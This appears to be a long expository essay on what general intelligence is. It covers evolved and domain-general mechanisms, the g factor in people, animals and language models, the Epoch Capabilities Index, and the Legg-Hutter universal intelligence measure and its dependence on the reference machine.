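Natural selection can build a module only for a problem that recurs over many generations. But people also solve problems that none of their ancestors faced. *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) argues that modules alone cannot explain this. The paper adds that humans evolved in an environment that was far from stable. Pollen records from Europe show irregular shifts between moist forest and cold steppe over the past million years, and some climate changes took only decades. Flexible animals would have had an advantage in such conditions.

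Chiappe and MacDonald accept that a purely general problem-solver would be helpless, because it could not tell which of countless possible problems to work on. They think motives such as hunger solve this difficulty by setting a goal without fixing the method. A hungry child can cry, copy a sibling or work out how to open the cupboard. They therefore favour a mixture of modules for recurring problems and general abilities for new ones. The most important general ability is working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it.

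Evolution might have produced a mechanism for planning steps, but it would serve so many tasks that it could hardly be called specialised. This is a reply to the possible objection that specialised mechanisms can solve new problems because these usually have an old structure. Opening an unfamiliar lock, for example, means keeping a goal in mind and trying steps in order, and so did cracking a nut.

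Brain scans provide some evidence of general mechanisms. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) analysed scans of 449 adults doing three kinds of task: remembering whether a picture matched the one shown two places earlier, comparing pairs of patterned shapes, and doing spoken sums. For each task, the researchers subtracted the activity during an easier version or, for the sums, while participants listened to a story. They divided each half of the cortex into 180 areas. Ten of these formed a closely connected core that was strongly active in all three comparisons, and 17 more formed a weaker surrounding group. John Duncan, one of the researchers, calls this the multiple-demand system. According to *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients*, it does little during habitual tasks and becomes active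 when people face new problems.

However, a scan cannot show that an area performs the same computation each time, because each area contains a vast number of neurons and could house several specialised circuits. Evidence from brain damage shows what people lose without the system. According to Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, damage to these areas is associated with a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That loss predicts patients' difficulties with several classic laboratory tests, but it did not predict difficulties with a task closer to everyday life. The multiple-demand system therefore seems to be domain-general without accounting for everything people mean by general intelligence.

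Reading shows that a specialised system in an adult brain can result from learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so humans cannot have evolved a module for reading. Yet brain damage can impair reading while leaving other abilities intact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such selective impairment among the standard signs of a separate system. This weakens any argument directly from specialised brain areas to evolved modules, because a general learner would also develop specialised skills through practice. Arithmetic is another recent invention, and Assem and colleagues found that it uses the multiple-demand system. Both skills also rely on older abilities, such as vision and language, so they show that people can put old abilities to uses for which those abilities did not evolve, but not that people could learn just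 anything.

### Culture and tools

Almost nobody would invent reading on their own. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human intelligence belongs to a "collective brain" more than to individual minds, because people copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to accumulate. Klotz's dates are consistent with this. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but the archaeological record shows symbolic thought and complex toolmaking only from around 77,000 years ago. Most of what people can do today is much more recent. Accumulated knowledge is a more likely explanation than better brains, though a late genetic change may have helped at the start.

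Culture explains the breadth of human abilities more than it explains human adaptability. No single person can design an airliner, perform heart surgery and run a central bank, so only societies have that breadth. But a baby adopted from another continent will learn the local language, tools and customs, while a cat in the same house will not, so adaptability also depends on having a brain that can learn what a society teaches.

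This matters when researchers compare machines with "a human". A language model is trained on the writing of millions of people. If the human participant can't use a library, the test compares one person's memory with the knowledge of a whole society.

### What birds can show about flight

Humans, with or without their libraries, are the only agreed example of general intelligence. Flight illustrates how much one example can show. A scientist who had never seen anything fly except birds would know that something heavier than air can fly, and that having warm blood or laying eggs does not prevent it. But every bird also has feathers, a beak and wings, and the scientist could not tell which of these flight requires. A bat would show that flight does not require feathers or a beak, an aeroplane would show that it does not require flapping, and a hot-air balloon would show that it does not require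 wings. Seeing more birds would not help much, because birds inherited these features from common ancestors. Humans also share common ancestors, so all eight billion of them still count as one example.

The scientist could still learn something from differences among birds. A bird that has lost a few feathers can still fly, while an ostrich has feathers and wings but cannot. Similarly, people who have been blind or deaf from birth can learn as widely as anyone else, so general intelligence does not require sight or hearing. This method works only for features that some people lack. Nobody has grown up without a body or without other people, so we cannot use it to test whether general intelligence requires either.

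Theory can also replace some of the missing examples. Physics shows that anything hovering in the air, bird or not, needs an upward force equal to its weight. Physicists can be confident of this because they have tested the laws of motion on many things besides birds, whereas no theory of intelligence has comparable support.

### A test for necessary features

*What General Intelligence Requires*, a July 2026 paper by the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi, accepts the sample of one and proposes a way to work with it. Bakshi began with thirty features that general intelligence might require and applied four criteria:

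- Necessity: any general intelligence would need the feature, and not just the human kind.
- Independence: the feature does not follow from another one on the list.
- Level specificity: the feature belongs to a level of description, such as computation or social institutions, in a way that no other entry captures.
- Evidential support: at least two independent research traditions provide grounds for it.

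After merging candidates that overlapped, Bakshi kept 23, including causal reasoning, embodiment and the transmission of culture.

Only the necessity criterion deals directly with the sample of one. Bakshi counts a feature as necessary if a system without it would fail across "some non-trivial class of domains". We can sometimes establish this by argument, without a second example of general intelligence. Barometers fall before storms, and a system that could not tell prediction from causation might try to prevent a storm by tampering with the barometer. Such a system would fail at many tasks that involve changing the world, whatever it was made of.

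The argument for embodiment is weaker. Bakshi cites evidence that human concepts grow out of bodily experience, as when people speak of grasping an idea. But this describes how humans acquired their concepts, and there may be other ways to acquire them. Bakshi concedes that the case for necessity is less secure for embodiment and social intelligence. Requiring two research traditions does not solve the problem, because anthropology, law and economics all study humans, so any agreement between them still rests on a single example.

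The criterion can also make too many abilities necessary for general intelligence. An animal without echolocation cannot hunt moths by sound in the dark. If such hunting is a non-trivial class of domains, echolocation is necessary for general intelligence and humans do not qualify. People can build sonar equipment, but if tools count, a machine without a body could likewise operate robots. Moth-hunting could be excluded as unimportant, but a list of important domains chosen by humans would probably bring back the circularity that LeCun and his co-authors object to.

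Proving by example that a feature is unnecessary for general intelligence requires a system that lacks the feature and is still generally intelligent. Someone convinced that intelligence needs a body can always insist that a bodiless system is not general. Researchers can avoid this objection only by agreeing beforehand on a test of generality that does not presuppose a body. Bakshi offers five testable predictions, including that progress in connecting symbols to the world will not carry over to causal reasoning. A correlation above 0.7 between scores for the two, across at least ten families of AI models, would count against that prediction. But this tests whether the two features are independent, and a feature can be independent of the others without being necessary for general intelligence.

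### Animals and AI systems as further examples

Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens pulled up a length of string with their beaks, held it with a foot, and repeated this until they reached the meat. They found the solution suddenly, without gradual trial and error, although other ravens never found it. The sequence of movements was new, though each movement may have been innate.

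A raven can learn far fewer kinds of things than a person can, so it is not a second example if general intelligence is all or nothing. If generality comes in degrees, ravens are useful evidence about its lower levels, especially because their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. Features that evolved separately in adaptable birds and adaptable mammals are more likely to be necessary for generality than features found only in humans. Relative brain size may be one such feature, since Chiappe and MacDonald cite studies linking larger forebrain structures to more frequent innovation in both birds and primates. Correlations between animals' scores on different tests may provide similar evidence.

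Monkeys are a less independent comparison because they are closely related to us. In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026) scanned people and two macaques as they found their way through mazes on a screen. Some of the regions active in the macaques corresponded to the human multiple-demand system. But the macaques had one large patch of activity on the side of the frontal lobe where humans have several, and only one of the two showed strong activity in the parietal lobe. A single task also cannot show that a network is domain-general, and even a perfect match between the species might only mean that both inherited the network from a common ancestor.

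AI systems do not share our biological ancestry, but language models learn from human writing. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of the Wason puzzle to people and to models such as GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. The models generally did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Among the people, only the slowest 15 per cent beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The models had no evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, so the pattern can arise without one. But they may have learned the pattern from human writing, or both people and models may reason better about realistic situations because they encounter them more often. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that every intelligent system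 would share this pattern.

The human features that the models lack are more informative than the ones they share. A glider with wings shaped like a bird's still proves that flight does not require feathers. Similarly, a language model that solves a reasoning problem without a body shows that solving that problem does not require a body, even though the people who wrote its training text all had one. Extending this conclusion from one problem to general intelligence would require showing that the model is itself general, which a list of its similarities to people cannot do.

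## The general factor in test scores of people, animals and AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor summarises this tendency, and it is psychologists' best-known evidence for general intelligence. Researchers have since found similar factors in mice, monkeys and language models, and some take this as evidence that they have general intelligence too. Whether they are right depends on what such a factor is and what could produce it.

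### How psychologists extract a factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics, along with their ability to tell musical notes apart. He calculated the correlation between each pair of results, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. The correlations were positive, and Krakauer notes that researchers have since found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, across many populations and cultures. Spearman thought that every score reflected a general ability, g, and an ability specific to that test.

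Suppose many people take four tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial puzzles, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. A researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely scores spread, so the four tests have a total variance of 4. Principal component analysis, a common method, then looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, with the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½, and the variance of the sum is

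(½)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

The 4 is the number of tests, and the 12 is the number of pairs, six, counted twice, as the formula for the variance of a sum requires. Mathematicians call the result the first eigenvalue of the correlation table. Dividing it by the total variance of 4 gives 62.5 per cent, which is the share of the variation in all four scores that can be summarised by a single number for each person. If the tests were unrelated, that share would be only 25 per cent.

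The percentage also depends on the method. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. In this example, a factor that correlates at about 0.71 with every test reproduces the whole table, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. This factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance rather than 62.5. In real human data, according to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

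### Correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could appear without any general ability. In one example, the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, and each person is strong in some and weak in others at random. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements. Any two tests share about 250 elements, half of what each uses, so their correlation is about 0.5. Four such tests produce the same table as before and the same first eigenvalue of 2.5. If there were ten tests, all ten would use only about one of the 1,000 elements, but the correlation between any two tests would still be about 0.5.

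Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help one another grow. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, and a child who knows more words finds lessons easier to remember. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone, K, plus a fraction m of the other's final level:

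x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

Even if K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the final levels correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). If m is a quarter, the correlation is 0.47.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, which is a statistical pattern, from psychological g, which would be a single capacity that causes the pattern. The pattern is among the best-established findings in psychology. But correlations alone cannot show whether the pattern comes from one capacity, from overlapping elements or from abilities that grew together. Researchers need other evidence to distinguish these explanations, such as how the correlations change as children develop.

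### One factor or several

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, argued in the 1930s that a single factor hides important differences. Of two people with the same overall score, one may be better with words and the other at spatial puzzles. Thurstone developed methods for extracting several factors and arrived at seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and reasoning. But these abilities correlated with one another, so psychologists could extract a general factor from them too.

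In 1993 John Carroll combined the two views after reanalysing hundreds of earlier studies. He put g at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills, such as spelling, at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which comes from learning. Psychologists later merged this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, even though Horn never accepted that there was a g at the top. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from this theory.

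The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a more fundamental criticism in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), accusing psychologists of reification, or treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing in the head. Thurstone's factors described the same data as Spearman's, and Gould argued that there was no mathematical reason to believe in one set rather than the other. The statistician Cosma Shalizi added in a 2007 essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*, that any table of positive correlations must produce a first component to which every test contributes positively, so finding one adds nothing to what the correlations already showed. Shalizi also pointed out that psychologists help create the pattern, because they tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with existing ones.

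Defenders of g reply that it predicts how people do in school and at work, which a meaningless number could not do. They also argue that it does not depend much on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites research in which factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

These replies show that g measures something real and stable about people, but not that it has a single cause. In Thomson's model, people who were strong in more of the elements would also do better in most jobs. Different sets of tests would also agree, since people's totals on two sets of 20 tests that drew on the elements as described above would correlate at 0.95. Similarly, the size of a country's economy predicts a lot about its citizens' lives, although it is only the sum of countless separate transactions.

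### A population can have a general factor when its members are narrow

Even if the general factor had a single underlying cause, that would not show that anyone's mind is general. If researchers tested a hundred chess programs on openings, endgames, tactics and speed chess, the programs running on faster computers would tend to do better on all four tests. The scores would therefore correlate and produce a large general factor, even though the programs can only play chess. Conversely, in a village where everyone can cook, drive, sing and do accounts, but skill at one is unrelated to skill at the others, researchers would find no general factor, although every villager can do more kinds of things than any of the programs.

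The way psychologists design tests widens the gap. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that test designers remove questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong, because these do not help rank people. Nearly every adult can follow a simple story or find the way around an unfamiliar house. Abilities like these make people seem general compared with machines, but they contribute almost nothing to g because people hardly differ in them.

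Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' own measure of generality avoids this problem by scoring each agent separately. It describes how consistently an agent succeeds up to a given level of difficulty. On 25 puzzles about completing a series of letters, one human participant was more general than a computer program but less capable, because the program solved more difficult problems while missing some easier ones. On another test, however, a group of simple learning programs scored as more general than people of similar capability. This doesn't mean that those programs can learn a wider range of things than a person can. The measure describes consistency within a chosen set of tasks, so a high score on a narrow set is little evidence of breadth.

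### General factors in animals

The largest review of g in other species is *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) by Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik. They concluded that the evidence was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still had to confirm what the factor meant, especially in primates. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a g factor in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds. The factor typically explains around 40 per cent of the variance, close to the human figure. These reports suggest that g does not depend on language or schooling.

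Some animal studies found much weaker evidence of a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* reanalysed the scores of individual apes and monkeys from seven species and found that differences between individuals mattered little, while the kind of task and the animal's species each explained 17 per cent of the variance. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, found a general factor, but it accounted for only a small part of the variance in each task. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, tested 36 wild magpies in Australia. Tests of learning, spatial memory and judging quantities formed one component, and a test of learning by watching another bird formed a separate one. This evidence is tentative because the study had few birds and only one social test, but it suggests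 that some animal studies find a single factor because they leave out social tasks.

Correlations between animals' scores can also have causes that have little to do with intelligence. Most experiments reward success with food, so a hungry or bold mouse may do better on every test than a timid one that has just eaten. Even when the cause is mental, it may differ between species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the suggestion that other animals rely more on simple associations between events, while people are more likely to work out rules.

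Predictive value could help settle the matter, as it partly does for people. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a study that tested wild mice on attention, problem-solving, learning and self-control, and then recorded how long they lived. Mice that were better at solving problems and restraining themselves survived longer, but a combined score for general intelligence, or g, did not predict survival in this population.

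### General factors in AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models and found a general factor stronger than the human one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor across 156 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did the same in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* for models with scores on at least eight recent benchmarks. Krakauer's analysis is smaller but follows the factor over time.

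| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | created since 2023 | about 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, for example, the first principal component explains 62.5 per cent of the variance in four tests but only 54 per cent in twelve. Similar tests also produce a larger factor than varied ones. Ilić and Gignac suspected that the similarity of their benchmarks had inflated their result. They declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they thought a test of such intelligence should include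 spatial as well as verbal tasks. According to Krakauer, they preferred "artificial general achievement" because the benchmarks seemed to measure acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

Krakauer's 39 models date from 2019 to 2025, and only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first eigenvalue was 4.5 out of a possible 5, which gives the 90 per cent in the table.

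Part of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything. To remove that effect, Krakauer estimated how well a model should do on each benchmark given its release date, and analysed how far each model was above or below that level. The first component still explained 77 per cent. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores 10,000 times, a component that large almost never appeared. The factor therefore reflects more than improvement over time.

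The "fall" in Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, is less certain. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each group, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between early and mid-2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, for instance in programming. But it could also have happened because the best models were approaching full marks on older benchmarks. The remaining differences between them would then be small and partly due to chance, which weakens correlations even if no model has specialised.

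Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another, which the general factor conceals. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If a teacher rewrites each pupil's marks as differences from that pupil's own average, anyone above average in some subjects must be below it in others. With five tests that count about equally, the subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, almost identical to Krakauer's −0.24.

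The correlations adjusted only for release date are better evidence of separate abilities. The correlation was 0.90 between school arithmetic and programming and 0.86 between competition mathematics and advanced science, but only 0.47 between school arithmetic and advanced science. This pattern resembles the broad abilities below g in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy. It is still unclear how many such abilities models have. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that different studies have found one, two and three factors, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task.

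### Why the models' scores correlate

A large general factor in AI models may reflect how companies build them. Suppose a town's schools differ mainly in their budgets. Richer schools can afford better football coaches, music teachers and laboratories, so schools with better football results will also tend to have better concerts and science marks. The money is a real common cause, but playing football and playing the violin are still separate abilities, and the school has to pay for each one.

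Model size could have a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable values set in training, tended to score higher on the general factor, although the gains diminished as models grew. Larger models also cost more to train, and companies that can afford them can usually afford better data and more skilled staff. Krakauer's adjustment for release date removes only part of this effect, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. The study had parameter counts for only 13 models, too few to separate the effect of size from those of other factors.

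Training data is another possible cause. Developers collect different amounts of text, and a bigger collection from the web normally contains more history, more code and more mathematics at once. A model trained on more text could then improve on many benchmarks together even if learning history did not help it program. Krakauer adds that developers train models with known benchmarks in mind, which seldom happens in research on human intelligence. The models are also less independent of one another than people in a psychological study, since 21 of the 39 come from OpenAI or Anthropic and successive releases from one company have a lot in common.

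Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component of the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest. These models were unusually good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had focused on programming, and the benefits apparently did not spread to everything else.

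There is also some evidence that skills transfer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers were unlikely to have trained them. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training a model on one subject and measuring its progress in unrelated ones. Unlike correlations between finished models, such experiments could test whether skills transfer.

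Krakauer writes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". That is accurate if it means only that one factor explains most of the differences between models, but the hundred chess programs would also have general intelligence in that sense. The evidence that language models have far more breadth than chess programs is the range of things they can do, not the size of the factor.

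### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of a general factor for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. Because old and new models may have few tests in common, Epoch uses item response theory, a method that educational researchers devised to compare pupils who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. In its basic form, the expected score is

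1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks. If a model does well on a benchmark that defeats most others, its estimated capability rises more than if it does well on an easy one.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 should therefore do better than Astra on a typical benchmark of the kind in the index. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a score 3 per cent higher does not mean 3 per cent more intelligence, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. No number on the scale marks human-level ability.

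The index also cannot prove that models have a single general ability, because its formula assumes one number per model. Epoch found that this number predicts benchmark scores well, but it would do so in the contingent world too. A model with a higher overall score may still be worse at a particular subject. Lee broke the scores down in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, when Epoch's estimate for Astra was 166. Astra then led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering.

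A high score is even weaker evidence of how a model will perform on tasks unlike those in the benchmarks. In November 2026 Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models also fall short in adaptability. In August 2026 Epoch had models play a long strategic board game repeatedly, and they showed little or no improvement with practice.

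## Universal intelligence, a definition without a human yardstick

The g factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index both compare members of a group with one another, using tests that people chose. Universal intelligence scores a single agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, by its average success over every task a computer could set. It is meant to avoid the need for a comparison group or human-chosen tests.

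Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derived the measure from definitions of human intelligence. Legg is the former employee of Goertzel's who suggested the name AGI. He and Hutter collected dozens of definitions and worked mainly from ten, most by psychologists. In nearly all of these, an individual tries to achieve something in an environment that is partly unknown, and so has to learn. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

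This sentence lists no abilities, whereas a statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter regard such abilities as ways to achieve goals, and another kind of mind might achieve the same goals in other ways. Their definition therefore avoids the human checklist that makes *A Definition of AGI* circular.

### The formula

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter have the agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Rewards take the place of instructions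 because a tester cannot explain a task in words to a dog or a simple program.

An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment in a set E. The other symbols are:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
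- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit environment 1/2,048.

The weights are necessary because a finite total cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments on the principle of Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. Unequal weights also mean that the no free lunch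 theorem does not apply to the measure, because the theorem treats all problems as equally likely.

Because total reward is limited, each environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much early success counts. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds as it explores, then 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second overtakes it after round 640. Without the limit, which agent is better would depend on how much one values later rewards.

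A specialised system scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would get high rewards in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation.

### Changing the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. An idealised computer, called the reference machine, defines that language. An example with two environments shows why the choice of machine matters. In the first, one of two buttons lights up and the agent earns a reward for pressing it. The second is chess. A simple learner has an expected reward of 0.8 from the buttons and 0.1 from chess, while a chess program has 0 and 0.9.

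Suppose the button game takes 2 bits to program in an ordinary programming language and chess takes 5. Real programs would be far longer, but these lengths keep the arithmetic simple. The weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.203 and the chess program scores 0.9/32 = 0.028. Now suppose chess enthusiasts design a language with a built-in command for setting up a chess game. Chess then takes 2 bits, and the button game, which programmers must spell out, takes 5.

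| Language | Weight of button game | Weight of chess | Simple learner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.203 | 0.028 |
| Chess enthusiasts' | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.050 | 0.225 |

The agents have not changed, but their ranking has reversed. Both languages are also legitimate, because programmers can write any program in either.

For many purposes, Kolmogorov complexity hardly depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another with a translator added, so the two complexities of any object differ by at most the translator's length. If the object is a file of a billion bits, a translator of 100 bits makes no practical difference. But the formula for universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that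 environments of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score, even though nearly all environments are more complex. A new language can change the relative lengths of these short programs the most.

### Bad reference machines

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed the extent of this problem using a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more credence, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can have higher universal intelligence than AIXI, as long as AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

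Leike and Hutter constructed machines on which AIXI behaves foolishly. Suppose the machine has a very short program for a world that seems normal while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it acts. If AIXI considers this world 100 times as likely as all others together, its expected reward from acting is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it will do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. Experience cannot correct the belief, because an agent that never acts sees what it would see in a normal world. In a game of predicting zeros and ones, a similar machine can make AIXI predict correctly only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another machine that prevents a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

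The measure has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action decides whether it receives full reward forever or none. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever they do afterwards. With a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

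Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does better than another in some environments and at least as well in all the rest. At the first point where two agents would act differently, one environment can reward the first agent's choice and another the second's. A machine can give either environment enough weight to determine which agent ranks higher, so the reversal in the chess example could happen to any pair. The 2007 paper listed objectivity among the measure's merits, while admitting that rankings could change with the machine. Eight years later Hutter, who co-wrote that paper, called the measure "entirely subjective".

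The usual reply is to choose a simple machine that nobody has designed to favour a particular agent. Legg and Hutter expected switching between such machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Legg and Joel Veness tested this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by running agents on random programs in BF, a language with very few commands. The results were sensible and stayed much the same after small changes to the language, though such changes are a mild test. BF was the first machine they tried, so they had not searched for one that gave good results, but they acknowledged that it was only one data point.

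Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, either. One could require a short translator between it and some trusted machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone must then choose the trusted machine. Even then, the requirement may not exclude bad machines. In the example where AIXI is deterred from acting, the bad machine needs at most seven extra bits to run the normal machine's programs.

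Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts as if it were true. This can free AIXI from a bad starting belief, although exploration may also lead an agent into a trap it cannot escape. Exploration improves only the agent, so a tester still has to choose which machine to use for scoring.

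### From the definition to a test

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly. Showing that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason.

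Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes ten particular tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed all ten. Similarly, developers can train an AI system for any fixed intelligence test, so it makes some sense to keep the definition separate from the tests that approximate it.

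*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed such a test. It replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a version by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Doubling the running time therefore raises the total by as much as adding one bit to the program. Once a tester has found one program that works, programs that run too long can't have a lower total, so the search for the program with the lowest total eventually ends.

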